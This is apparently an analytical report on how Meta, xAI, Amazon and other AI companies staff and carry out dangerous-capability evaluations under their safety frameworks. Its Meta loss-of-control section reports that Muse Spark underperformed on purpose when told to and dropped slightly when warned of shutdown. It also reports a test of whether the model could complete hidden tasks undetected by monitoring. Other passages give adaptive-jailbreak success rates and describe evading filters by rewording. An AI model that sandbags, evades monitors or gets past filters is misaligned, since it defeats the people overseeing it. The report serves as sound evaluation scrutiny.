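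A company could have a large testing team without mentioning audits anywhere, since auditors are not evaluators. The zeros for audits still matter because a company behind schedule can easily shorten or skip a test, and outsiders would rarely find out. Without an auditor, the only people who notice may be those who made the decision.

Meta's score of zero predates its new framework, which mentions an internal governance function that "periodically reviews" how the company manages risk and has sufficient access and resources to do so. Meta would probably earn some credit for this now. But in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which had seen the new framework, still told Meta to establish auditing mechanisms for it.

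Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54 per cent overall if it copied the best clause that any of the twelve had written on each criterion. It would score 75 per cent for governance, where the median was only 20. They suggest that good governance practices already exist, in banking and nuclear power for instance, and that AI companies haven't adopted them. The criticism is fair, because a company can name the person in charge of its tests without solving the difficult scientific problem of setting a threshold for a dangerous ability.

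### Whether a policy should say who does the work

The companies can reasonably reply to the watchdogs that a framework is a policy for making certain decisions, not a staffing plan. On this view, a framework needn't describe a testing team any more than a bank's lending policy needs to list its loan officers, and headcounts belong in budgets, which change every year.

Stelling and colleagues judged only what the companies had written, and they acknowledge that a company with strong internal practices but sparse documentation would score lower than it deserves.

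Google DeepMind probably has a stronger evaluation team than xAI despite its lower governance score, which suggests that these scores are a poor guide to evaluation teams. Google DeepMind scored 12 per cent for governance, below seven of the nine late adopters, including Naver and xAI. Stelling and colleagues attribute its lower marks partly to vague phrasing. But the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, who assess the testing that companies have done, gave Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, compared with a D+ for Meta and a D- for xAI.

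An ambitious clause may even be a sign that a company has little to test. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest-scoring company was outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider the leading developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI). One explanation they offer is that smaller developers can make bold promises more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out.

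So the reply is a good answer to anyone who treats a framework with little detail about staff as proof of a small team, but it is a weaker defence of leaving staff out altogether. Meta, Magic and Nvidia all included a sentence or two about staff. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the European Union's code of practice, has headings for qualified evaluation teams and adequate resources. A company could fill those in without publishing its payroll, for example by stating that employees with doctorates in biology will design the biological tests, or that the head of testing has a separate budget.

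The companies also promised in Seoul to assign roles and "sufficient resources" to this work. If they don't demonstrate that in the framework, they need to do so elsewhere. The reply also doesn't justify the word "may", since the purpose of a policy is to settle in advance what a company will do.

If, as the reply holds, a framework gives outsiders no information about staff, then a company also cannot cite its framework as evidence that it built a team. The nine companies that published frameworks are then in much the same position as the eight that didn't, and each has to show its testing capacity in some other way. For the eight, the lack of a framework doesn't prove that nobody is testing.

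Outsiders have little evidence of whether a company follows its framework. The Future of Life Institute lists Meta's framework as "substantially implemented", apparently based on Meta's own account, and xAI's as still in progress. Stelling and colleagues argue that without independent audits, outsiders cannot distinguish a company that does more than its framework says from one that does less. They cite xAI as an example of doing less, because it released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its test results.

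Meta's framework offers a partial way around this. It promises that the report accompanying each new frontier model will describe the "time and resources spent" on evaluations and the access Meta gave to internal and external evaluators. If Meta keeps that promise, readers can compare the resources it used to evaluate a model with those it said it would provide.

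## Does Meta's testing record show a team of its own?

Meta almost certainly has its own evaluation team, although it hasn't disclosed the team's size. The best evidence is three test reports on its Muse Spark models, which it published between April and July 2026. Meta's staff ran most of the tests, wrote some of them, and checked whether their own set-up was limiting the model's performance. They relied on outside firms much more for biology than for cyberattacks. The two later reports left out some of the most informative tests from the first.

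In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026), Meta only partly keeps its promise to describe the time and resources spent on testing. The report gives the hours and computing power the model could use on various tasks, but not how many people worked on the tests or for how long.

### From Llama to Muse Spark

Before Muse Spark, Meta's main models were the Llama family, which anyone could download. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, two months after publishing its first framework. The model card covered chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks in a few paragraphs. Meta wrote that it had tested for both and that Llama 4 would not plausibly enable a catastrophic cyberattack, but it published no scores. An outsider couldn't tell how many people had worked on the tests or for how long.

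A year later, Meta reported a score for one of those models, Llama 4 Maverick, as a comparison for Muse Spark. Maverick scored 26.1 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, about half of Muse Spark's 49.7 per cent.

Meta's work on cybersecurity tests goes back further, to at least December 2023, when its researchers released CyberSecEval, a public set of tests for whether a model writes insecure code or helps with attacks. They released a larger version in April 2024, a month before the Seoul summit. The bibliography of Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) credits at least three people, Cyrus Nikolaidis, Daniel Song and Spencer Whitman, on both the April 2024 version and the first Muse Spark report. So Meta seems to have had some people with relevant skills before it promised anything in Seoul.

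Others arrived later. In mid-2025 Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI, which also tested models, and hired its chief executive to lead a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. That division built Muse Spark. At least five people who wrote the first Muse Spark report had published research with Scale AI in 2025, and some of them had written papers together. Meta apparently brought in part of an existing group, which is faster than recruiting strangers one at a time.

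### Who is behind the reports

The title pages of all three reports credit the two teams that Meta had told the Future of Life Institute about, one for preparedness, red-teaming and alignment, and the other for AI security.

Each report also lists contacts for readers. The April report lists Summer Yue, one of the former Scale AI researchers. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), from June, lists Yue and Nathaniel Li, and the July report lists only Li. The change may mean that Li ran the later project. Meta doesn't give their job titles, so readers can't tell whether either is the Director of Alignment and Risk.

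Their earlier work is easier to trace. Li is the first-listed author of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a widely used test of knowledge that could help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and a co-author of the Virology Capabilities Test. Cristina Menghini, the first person on the April author list, helped write a test of whether models lie under pressure. Meta used all three tests on Muse Spark. Having helped design such tests, Li and Menghini should be able to judge what a score means.

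The April author list, as Meta reproduces it in the July bibliography, has 119 names, but this isn't a count of evaluators. Only about a third of the report's 157 pages deal with severe risks. The rest cover matters such as flattery, personality and ordinary content rules, and many of the authors presumably worked on those. The list doesn't give roles, so it doesn't show who worked on testing full-time, who was a contractor, or who has since left. But if even one in five authors worked mainly on severe risks, Meta would have had more than twenty people doing so.

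### Chemical and biological weapons

Meta started with three outcomes it wants to prevent. In the first, people with low or moderate skill obtain weapons of low or medium impact. In the second, a skilled group produces a high-impact weapon comparable to a known one. In the third, a skilled group develops a new kind of biological weapon. Meta put off a full assessment of the third outcome until a later release made it necessary.

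Many of Meta's tests came from outside organizations. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, wrote three question sets on laboratory work. SecureBio also wrote a set of tasks in which the model designs DNA fragments and tries to get them past checks meant to catch dangerous orders. Muse Spark comfortably beat human experts on the question sets and did roughly as well as the leading rival models. Meta sensibly concluded that these scores couldn't settle whether the model would help an attacker. Most of the knowledge is also useful to legitimate biologists, and it is hard to know what score would indicate a meaningful risk.

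Meta developed 44 private tasks with Faculty, an AI company. Each task represents a step where a real attacker would probably get stuck. Fifteen are chemical, sixteen are biological, and thirteen cover practical matters such as planning and secrecy. According to Meta, the designers included "internal safety experts focused on chemical and biological risks", who worked with Faculty's staff and other specialists. This is the clearest evidence that Meta employs its own subject specialists, though it doesn't show how many.

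The tests needed a fair amount of preparation. Meta ran them on an isolated computing cluster because the questions are sensitive. Its helpful-only model still refused some tasks because Meta couldn't remove all the safety material from its training. So the testers wrote new standing instructions that told the model to answer questions on these subjects, and asked it for complete procedures. They gave three open-weight models the same instructions to keep the comparison fair. A company without experienced evaluators might easily have recorded the refusals as a lack of ability.

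Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task. Meta called an answer "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half the points and "likely enabling" if it earned at least 70 per cent. Muse Spark reached the lower threshold on 10 of the 15 chemical tasks, 8 of the 16 biological tasks and 12 of the 13 practical ones. The best open-weight model did about as well, reaching it on 8, 9 and 12 tasks respectively.

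These scores are rough. Meta used the best open-weight model to grade every answer, including its own. The experts also disagreed about which mistakes would ruin an attempt, so Meta left such mistakes out of the scoring. As a result, an answer with a fatal error could still count as enabling. On the other hand, the model had no tools or internet access, which probably lowered its scores. A separate group of consultants reviewed some of the tasks and answers and agreed that the model, without safeguards, could make an attack easier.

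Meta decided it couldn't rule out Muse Spark contributing substantially to an attack, and classed the model without safeguards as "high risk". This was a cautious reading, because people could already download a model of similar ability and Meta could have argued that Muse Spark added little to the danger.

It's harder to say how much of this judgement was Meta's own, because Deloitte, SecureBio, Frontier Design and Faculty all advised on the biology work. Most likely, Meta's staff ran the tests and helped design them, while outsiders supplied much of the biological and chemical expertise. If their contracts ended, Meta could probably rerun the existing tests but might struggle to write new ones.

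### Cyberattacks

Meta's own staff are more visible in the cyber tests. Its testers used Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking puzzles from professional competitions, and a larger collection of 198, some of which they had written themselves. They checked every successful attempt for cheating and discounted a few in which the model had used other people's published solutions.

Meta also tested the supporting software that a model needs to run commands and try again after a failure. Poor software can make a capable model look weak. Meta ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with the software it had used for Muse Spark on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger known flaws in real open-source programs. Claude scored 72.2 per cent, above the 66.6 per cent that Anthropic had reported, so Muse Spark's 43.5 per cent probably reflects the model and not poor elicitation.

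Meta's testers then read the records of the failed attempts. Muse Spark usually found the faulty part of a program but kept guessing at inputs that might trigger the fault. Claude more often compiled the program and watched what went wrong. Studying failures this way helps evaluators predict whether a slightly better model would suddenly succeed, which they can't do from a score alone.

Irregular, a security company, tested Muse Spark separately on its own private challenges. The model solved 19 of 27 challenges that needed a single skill, but none of the ten that required a complete attack across several machines. Meta ran the same challenges with its own software and found no significant difference, which means that its staff could reproduce a specialist firm's work.

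For fraud, Meta relied more on a contractor, Charlemagne Labs, which analysed the economics of large-scale scams and wrote a test in which the model tries to talk a simulated victim into a harmful action. Muse Spark did slightly better than four open-weight models. Meta judged the improvement too small to change what scammers could do, partly because the contractor's analysis suggested that conversation wasn't their main obstacle.

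Overall, Meta rated the cyber risk as "moderate or lower", even before safeguards.

### Loss of control

Meta asked whether Muse Spark could defeat two protections, the tests before release and the automated monitoring afterwards. It didn't try to list every way an AI system might escape human control.

Tests before release could fail if AI systems sped up AI research so much that evaluators couldn't keep up. Meta set reference points for this risk. Muse Spark solved 42.9 per cent of a set of programming problems that would each take a professional more than an hour, compared with a reference point of about 50 per cent. In a selection of machine-learning competitions, it earned a medal 15.8 per cent of the time, compared with a reference point of 60 per cent. But it stopped after about four hours on average, although it had 24. Meta took this as a sign of limited ability, but it could also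 reflect weak elicitation, since different software or instructions might have kept the model working.

The tests could also fail if a model did badly on purpose. When Meta's testers told Muse Spark to get biosecurity questions wrong, its accuracy fell by about 32 percentage points, while its general knowledge barely changed. A second model that read its reasoning caught more than 90 per cent of the deliberate failures, even when the testers had told Muse Spark to hide them. When the testers gave no such instruction but warned Muse Spark that it would be shut down if it proved too capable, its accuracy fell by about four points, and the drop was statistically significant on only two of six question sets.

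Meta found little sign that Muse Spark recognised the biology tests as tests. But the outside evaluator Apollo Research, using its own tests, found more of this awareness in Muse Spark than in any earlier model. Meta published Apollo's finding and investigated it further. It also acknowledged that a sufficiently clever model could underperform just enough for its results to look normal, and that behavioural tests alone can't rule this out.

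Meta tested the monitoring by giving Muse Spark a hidden task alongside its official one in 26 scenarios. The model completed both tasks without being caught 8.8 per cent of the time, well below Meta's reference point of 60 per cent. That threshold is generous, because a model that succeeded undetected half the time would also fall below it. Meta treats these figures as guides rather than automatic limits, so much depends on the judgement of the people reading them.

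### What Meta repeated

The June and July reports show that the team kept working. Meta published these and the April report within eleven weeks. The table compares how much of the April testing the team repeated for each later report.

| Test | Muse Spark (April) | Muse Spark Contemplating (June) | Muse Spark 1.1 (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 49.7% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
| 44 private weapons tasks | Run | No new results | No new results |
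| Cybench, one attempt | 65.4% | Assumed unchanged | 92.9% |
| CyberGym, one attempt | 43.5% | Assumed unchanged | 59.0% |
| Complete attacks across several machines | 0 of 10 | Assumed unchanged | 1 of 10 |
| Research tasks on which it beat the best human result | 5 of 20 | Not run | 7 of 20 |
| Machine-learning competitions | 15.8% | Not run | No new results |

Muse Spark Contemplating uses several copies of the model to work on a problem for longer. Meta ran what it called a "targeted subset" of the tests and assumed that this version was no better at cyberattacks than Muse Spark. Its main reason, which was fair, was that people could use this version only through a chat window and couldn't connect it to hacking tools. Meta also argued that this version would do no better for a given amount of computing. That argument is weak because this version is designed to use more computing, and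 Meta had found in April that Muse Spark solved more hacking puzzles when it could use more.

The July report is more thorough. Muse Spark 1.1 was the first version that Meta offered to outside developers, who could connect it to their own tools. The model scored high on Cybench, so Meta ran harder tests, as its procedure requires. Meta also added ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The model succeeded on only 5 of 869 tasks within two hours. Even so, Meta decided it could no longer rule out "high risk" for cyberattacks without safeguards, as it had in April. Muse Spark 1.1 also passed the reference point for programming, so Meta gave it newer and longer programming tests.

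Meta did less new work on biology. It repeated the question sets and the tasks with biological software, this time using a helpful-only model throughout. But it didn't repeat the 44 weapons tasks, which had contributed most directly to the "high risk" finding, and referred readers to the April report instead. Repeating them wouldn't have changed the model's category, which was already the higher one, but it might have shown how much worse the danger had become. Meta had warned in April that tools would probably raise the scores considerably, and in July it gave developers the means to add tools. The July report also gave no separate conclusion on new kinds of biological weapon, the assessment that Meta had postponed.

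Some of the comparisons in the July report are unreliable. Meta claims a "great improvement" in how often its model writes secure code. In the new figures, models get five attempts, but the figures for the original Muse Spark are identical to its single-attempt figures from April. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same model in both reports, also gained about eight points between them. The change in method could therefore explain nearly all of Muse Spark's gain.

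On the scam test, Muse Spark scored 57.3 in April and its successor scored 5.1 in July, and Meta doesn't explain the difference. The text describes a comparison with open-weight models, but the chart shows three closed ones. The chart may show how often each model agreed to play the scammer, since Gemini's score of 13.7 is close to the rate at which it agreed in April. Secure coding has little to do with catastrophic risk, but the scam test is Meta's test for large-scale fraud. Errors like these suggest that a capable team worked quickly and didn't check its work enough before publication.

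### Who can stop a release

The Future of Life Institute raised Meta's overall grade from D to D+ in its July 2026 index, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. The improved cyber testing in July came too late to count toward the grade. A D+ is still poor for a company with this much published testing. The index covers much more than testing, but some of the gaps concern testing.

None of the tests in Meta's reports measures how much the model helps real people. The biology tests measure what the model can do alone, and the scam test uses a simulated victim. Without a trial like Active Site's, Meta has to guess how much the model's good answers would help a beginner in a laboratory.

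Another gap is that Meta reports no independent audit of whether it followed its own framework or whether its conclusions matched the evidence. Outside firms did run some of the tests and advise on others.

An auditor might have questioned the biological safeguards. Meta found that Muse Spark was "high risk" without safeguards, so it had to show that they reduced the danger enough for release. The finished product refused 98 per cent of the harmful requests in one set of biology questions and did well against fixed attacks, which use the same trick on every question. But a determined attacker would adjust the trick after each refusal, and Meta's criteria for accepting the biological risk didn't require testing for that. When Meta did try adaptive attacks on a broader range of harmful requests, they eventually succeeded on 52 per cent of them. Meta points out that these attacks assumed a direct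 programming connection, which users of the chat product didn't have, and that the test left out some of Meta's monitoring.

By July, adaptive attacks rarely worked on general requests, and Meta had begun using them in its cyber tests too. For biology, it still reported only fixed attacks.

The testing did lead Meta to add safeguards before release. Meta's staff traced the weakness to the product's standing instructions and rewrote them, which lowered the figure from 63 per cent to 52 per cent. Meta also fixed most of the weaknesses that an outside red team had found.

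It's less clear whether the testers could have stopped the launch. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk decided Muse Spark's risk category in consultation with legal, policy and compliance staff. Meta doesn't specify which of them had the final say on release, and its framework is also unclear on this. Before the final assessment, Meta had also given early versions to a small share of its users, after preliminary tests and with the chemical and biological safeguards switched on. The July report has a shorter governance section that doesn't identify the decision-makers. None of the three reports describes a case in which Meta's evaluators got a model delayed.

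## Does xAI have people behind its thresholds?

xAI has had safety staff, but probably too few to run a serious evaluation programme. In mid-2025 the company, which Elon Musk founded and which makes the Grok models, counted four technical employees working mainly on safety. It seems not to have given a number since. Its frameworks of August and December 2025 set numerical limits, which few AI companies do, but one or two engineers could have checked whether a model met them. xAI removed both limits in June 2026.

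### From a draft to a framework without numbers

xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, in time for the Paris deadline. It promised a revision and missed its own date for it in May. In July the Future of Life Institute was still urging xAI to bring its "current draft safety framework" up to the standard of Anthropic's and OpenAI's. xAI released Grok 4 that same month, so its newest model came out before it had finished the rules for testing it.

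xAI (2025) issued a full version on 20 August, fifteen months after the Seoul summit, and has replaced it twice since.

| | 20 August 2025 | 30 December 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical limits | Two | The same two | None |
| Tests named | Five public benchmarks and a test for flattery | The same | None |
| Outside advisers named | SecureBio, NIST, RAND, EBRC | The same | None |
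| Checks on compliance | Regular reviews, anonymous reporting by staff | Adds "periodic audits" by risk owners | Legal and compliance reviews |
| Condition for release | Meeting the limits, unless benefits outweigh the risk | The same, with a review of test results | xAI judges the risks "acceptable" |

The advisers were a strong point of the August version. Besides SecureBio, they included the US government's standards agency (NIST), the research institute RAND, and a consortium of engineering biologists (EBRC). xAI credited them with helping to identify the steps where an attacker would most need assistance. A company with few biologists could sensibly get that advice from outside.

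The December version was mainly a legal update for California's new AI law. xAI assigned its risk owners, the unnamed employees responsible for each risk, to audit whether the company followed the framework, so they would partly be checking their own work. xAI also seems to have pasted text from the August document without reading it closely, since a stray footnote and page number interrupt a sentence describing one biology test. This is weak evidence about testers, but it doesn't suggest that many people were maintaining the document.

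The June 2026 version follows the European Union's code of practice and describes a much larger programme. xAI says it conducts "state-of-the-art model evaluations", which may include simulations, expert red-teaming and trials measuring how much a model helps people. It also refers to tiers for each category of risk but doesn't publish them. Four people could not run a programme like that. Either xAI had hired many more by then, or it was listing methods that the European code recommends. The document doesn't show which, because its single paragraph on governance doesn't mention a team or a decision-maker.

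### What a breach would trigger

xAI's limit on biology and chemistry shows how much work such a threshold requires. xAI first listed five areas in which it didn't want Grok to give detailed help: planning an attack, getting around controls on supplies, obtaining dangerous materials, understanding what makes a pathogen spread or kill, and carrying out the laboratory methods. It then worked with SecureBio to write a private set of questions, some harmless and others in the restricted areas.

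xAI puts the questions to Grok and counts how many of the restricted ones it answers. Grok passes the test if it answers fewer than one in 20 of them. AI filters monitor conversations for the restricted subjects and return a short refusal when they find one. The limit applies to the system xAI deploys, so the count presumably includes the effect of those filters. xAI presumably asks the harmless questions to show that the filters don't block ordinary science.

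If Grok answers more than that, it fails what xAI calls its "risk acceptance criteria" for deployment. The last section of the same document could allow xAI to release the model without the natural next step of improving the filters and retesting. It says that for some kinds of release the benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". xAI gives a reasonable example, in which a model that is good at hacking might go to a few trusted defenders, but the exception isn't limited to cases like that. In practice, a breach would start a discussion, and xAI doesn't specify who would take part or who would decide.

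There is a good argument for measuring refusals, since an attacker who uses Grok through xAI's own services gets the filtered product, and the company can easily rerun the test for every release. But a refusal rate doesn't measure what the model could do if the filters failed. A model that knew no biology could have the same refusal rate as one that could guide an expert through making a virus, and an evaluation team exists largely to tell the two apart.

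The limit is also looser than it seems. xAI doesn't specify how many questions it asks or whether the test includes attempts to trick the filters. Grok would pass if it answered 4 per cent of restricted questions. But if each rewording of a question had the same independent 4 per cent chance of getting through, someone who tried 20 rewordings would have about a 56 per cent chance of at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, and a good filter might refuse some questions every time, so the true figure could be much lower. Measuring it would take people who spend their time attacking the filters.

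xAI's other limit concerned loss of control. It used MASK, a public test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer when it is under pressure to lie. To pass, the model had to be dishonest less than half the time, so one that lied in 49 cases out of 100 would meet the standard. It's hard to see what danger this would catch. A model could be fairly honest and still good at evading its operators, and a model that lied a third of the time would be worrying even though it passed.

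METR counts xAI among the six late adopters with capability thresholds, but both of xAI's numerical thresholds measured how a model behaves, not what it can do. xAI also ran tests of ability, including the Virology Capabilities Test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) and the hacking puzzles in Cybench. It set no limits for these tests, so no score could have breached the framework. In August xAI wrote that it planned to add more thresholds. It repeated that sentence word for word in December, and six months later it removed the two thresholds it had.

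### Many subjects, mostly borrowed tests

xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, found that the company wouldn't answer questions about whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, denied that the company had done no testing. He wrote that it had run "dangerous capability evals" on the model, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Marks works for a competitor, but outsiders had no way to answer his questions.

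Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, came with a model card covering biology, chemistry, cyberattacks and deception. But the tests were mainly public benchmarks, including WMDP, the Virology Capabilities Test, Cybench and MASK, and xAI named no outside evaluator. xAI also reported nothing on whether the model could speed up AI research, an omission that a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute counted among the "gaping holes" in its testing.

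Covering many subjects doesn't show that a company has many evaluators. Outside experts had already written the questions and settled the correct answers, so the company could add a subject by downloading another test.

A company needs specialists mainly to follow up a worrying score. For example, when Meta's model did well on Cybench, Meta's staff tested it on harder hacking tasks. xAI's frameworks required no such follow-up, so a Grok model could have done very well on every capability test without anyone having to do more work.

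Elicitation is another part of evaluation that public benchmarks don't provide. In the survey for its July 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute asked whether companies had trained their models further on dangerous tasks to see how capable they could become. Neither xAI nor OpenAI had, but OpenAI had tested helpful-only versions, which serve a similar purpose. A year later the reviewers still described xAI's elicitation as weak.

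xAI may have used outside evaluators more than it disclosed. In the survey for the December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute asked whether companies had commissioned independent tests before release, and if so, from whom. xAI answered yes for Grok 4 but didn't list any organisations. OpenAI listed more than half a dozen. In its August framework, xAI also cited "independent third-party assessments" showing that its current models were worse at complex cyberattacks than a human professional. It didn't name the assessors there either. The same sentence appears in the December framework, although xAI had released Grok 4.1 in the meantime. The assessors may have tested the new model and reached the same conclusion, or xAI may have copied the sentence along with the stray footnote.

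For nuclear and radiological weapons, xAI relied mostly on reasoning. It argued that its models hadn't learned any secret nuclear information and that governments guard nuclear material too closely for non-secret information to be useful. That position is defensible for a company with no nuclear experts, and it requires almost no resources to maintain.

xAI also treats the public as a source of test results. Grok answers people openly on X, Musk's social network, and xAI described watching those exchanges as an "accelerant" for identifying risks. Watching a model in use can find some faults. As Nolan reported, xAI said after releasing Grok 4 that it had spotted a problem: when asked its surname, the model searched the internet and came back with "MechaHitler", a name that an earlier version had given itself. The company had also spotted it looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own.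 xAI investigated and changed the model's standing instructions.

But anyone could notice these faults and was likely to complain about them, and basic testing before release might have caught them. Somebody using Grok to plan an attack would do it in private and wouldn't report that it had worked. xAI acknowledged part of this problem in the same framework, writing that private use makes third-party reports less useful.

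### The safety staff

The best evidence on staffing comes from xAI itself. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the company listed three full-time employees under "AI Safety Engineer" and one under "Product Safety". The three were responsible for fundamental research and for improving the model, such as by stopping users from getting around its refusals. The fourth did similar work on products. The survey question gave dangerous capability evaluations as an example of a safety team's work, but xAI didn't mention them in either description.

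Some of the four probably ran the tests that Hendrycks referred to, alongside their other work. Even if all four had done nothing else, they would have been fewer than the six researchers McCaslin and colleagues imagine spending eight weeks on elicitation for a single family of risks. In the same survey, xAI reported having no formal risk management requirements for using new models inside the company, but in December it promised to review catastrophic risks, such as a model evading oversight, before using a model widely in-house.

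The count of four people is old, and xAI may have hired since. The company appears to have left the team-size question blank in the December 2025 survey, though it answered others.

Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024 and became one of its leaders within months, describes the same period differently in a lawsuit he filed against the company in a California court in June 2026. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports his claim that Musk expected xAI to carry out proper safety testing, but that Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored those instructions and rejected the safety measures Kim pressed for. Kim also claims that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to give the company's leaders a presentation on AI safety. According to the lawsuit, he had warned repeatedly that neglecting safety would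 lead xAI to break the law, with violations ranging from discrimination to "proliferating weapons of mass destruction".

These are one side's allegations in a case about money, and xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to them. In the framework it published weeks before Kim left, xAI promised to protect employees from retaliation if they reported that the company wasn't following the framework. The June 2026 version, issued three weeks after he sued, doesn't include that promise, though xAI may have moved it to another policy.

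Kim's account doesn't contradict what Hendrycks wrote, because a company can run dangerous capability evaluations and still refuse to act on the concerns of the person asking for more. If Kim is right, xAI's problem was a lack of authority for safety staff as much as a lack of staff, since even someone in a leadership position who believed he had Musk's backing couldn't get safety measures adopted. Shortly before the lawsuit, Kim became president of the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs. *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reported in October that a former xAI engineer, apparently Kim, had told a New York City Council hearing about Grok's risks and his dismissal.

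xAI became part of SpaceX in February 2026. A much larger parent could pay for a proper evaluation team, and SpaceX has since promised the White House that it will form an internal safety team. There is no public sign that the merger itself added evaluators. xAI's first framework as a SpaceX company was also its first without numerical limits.

### The fall from D to F

xAI's overall grade in the AI Safety Index was a D in both 2025 editions and an F in July 2026, when it dropped from fourth place to seventh. The grades for each domain, which come from the July 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the July 2026 edition, show that testing wasn't the main reason.

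| Domain | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | D | D- |
| Current harms | D+ | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D+ | D |
| Existential safety | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | C- | D | F |
| Information sharing | C+ | C | D |
| **Overall** | **D** | **D** | **F** |

Risk assessment, the domain that covers dangerous capability evaluations, is the only one in which xAI did better in July 2026 than a year earlier. In July 2025 the institute found substantive testing at only three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and told xAI to publish its evaluations in future model cards. xAI then began to do so, and its grade rose from F to D before slipping slightly. Its grades for governance and information sharing have fallen more since December, each by about a full grade. Kim's lawsuit can't explain the governance grade, because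 he filed it after 3 June, when the institute stopped collecting evidence.

xAI's missing survey response is a caveat to the Future of Life Institute's 2026 finding of "no evidence of a meaningful safety team", but a reply might not have helped much. In July 2025, when xAI did answer and reported four people, the reviewers still failed it on risk assessment.

The reviewers found that no procedure connected a breached threshold to a decision about release. That was a little too harsh, because xAI's framework at the time made its two limits a condition of deployment. But it allowed a broad exception and named nobody to apply it, so their conclusion that the thresholds were "effectively non-binding" is fair. The June framework, which came out too late for them to consider, would have partly addressed this complaint, because xAI now requires an evaluation before public release. It would have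 strengthened another complaint, because the reviewers also want companies to set measurable thresholds and xAI had just deleted its own.

### What xAI has said for itself

xAI has rarely answered criticism of its safety work in any detail. When journalists asked about the December 2025 index, the company replied "Legacy media lies", which The American Bazaar described as apparently an automated response.

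xAI gave better evidence in its 2025 answers to a Future of Life Institute survey. It said that within the previous year it had successfully tested its ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours and return to an earlier version. It said it had also tested whether it could quickly tighten a model's safeguards or switch off features such as web browsing. Both abilities are valuable in an emergency, and some companies with better grades may not have practised them. But these are jobs for the engineers who run the service, and they help only after somebody has noticed the danger.

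xAI has also agreed, along with Microsoft and Google, to give the US government early access to its models, according to a May 2026 headline that Claims Journal carried. Government testers could find dangers that a small team would miss. xAI would still need employees who could prepare the models for them, understand what they found and persuade the company to act on it.

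## Who tests the models of Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia?

The Amazon Nova Responsible AI team tests Amazon's own models for severe risks and has published two reports on its findings. Amazon's staff ran most of the computerised tests but relied on an outside firm for the main studies of weapons. Microsoft has an experienced red team for its AI products, but it isn't clear who tests its own models for severe risks. Nvidia mentions teams that manage risk but doesn't name them, and there is even less evidence of what they test.

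### Why a large safety department is weak evidence

All three companies employed many people in security and responsible AI before the Seoul summit. Much of that work is red-teaming products, in which testers try to get a finished chatbot to leak a customer's data, insult somebody or explain how to commit a crime. Engineers then adjust the model or its filters until the trick stops working.

An evaluator of severe risks has to work out what the model could do if its filters failed, whether that is more than an attacker could get elsewhere, and whether the company should release the model. A good hacker can do some of this work, but most security engineers and specialists in content rules can't judge whether a model's advice would help someone grow a virus.

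Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* makes the same distinction, saying that severe risks "require specialized evaluation methods and safeguards" on top of the company's general work on responsible AI. For that general programme, Amazon Science's *Building trust into AI* lists more than 70 tools, over 500 research papers and tens of thousands of hours of staff training. Assessing severe risks is one of the programme's four phases, but the totals don't show how many people work on it.

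Some of the product testing is thorough. *Testing GenAI models alongside model builds*, by Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues, describes how a testing company, Chatterbox Labs, was brought in while Amazon was still building its Nova models. Amazon installed Chatterbox's software on its own network so the testers could check each new version soon after it appeared. Few outside evaluators get access that early. But the work covered general safety and security, so it doesn't show that anyone measured whether Nova could help build a weapon.

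A company's staffing is even harder to judge when it sells other developers' models. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers more than 100 open-weight models through its Bedrock service (Gillin, 2026, *AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads*). AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* describes customers who want the latest models as soon as possible after release. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, and Nvidia sells the chips that most developers use. A company in this position needs many people to secure the service and filter what passes through it, but those people may never have tested a model for severe risks, because the company can reasonably expect the original developer to have done so.

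### Amazon's reports on Nova

Amazon published its first results in July 2025. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) covered the company's most capable model at the time, which was tested in three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and the automation of AI research. Six months later, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) covered the same areas for a newer model. Each report concluded that its model was below all of Amazon's thresholds and safe to release.

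The teams began with public question sets on biology and chemistry. Two of these test whether a model can find a mistake planted in a laboratory procedure. The second report gives scores for three generations of models.

| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, biology | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, chemistry | 63% | 66% | 71% |
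| ProtocolQA (planted mistakes, multiple choice) | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-Bench (planted mistakes, written answers) | 11% | 23% | 24% |
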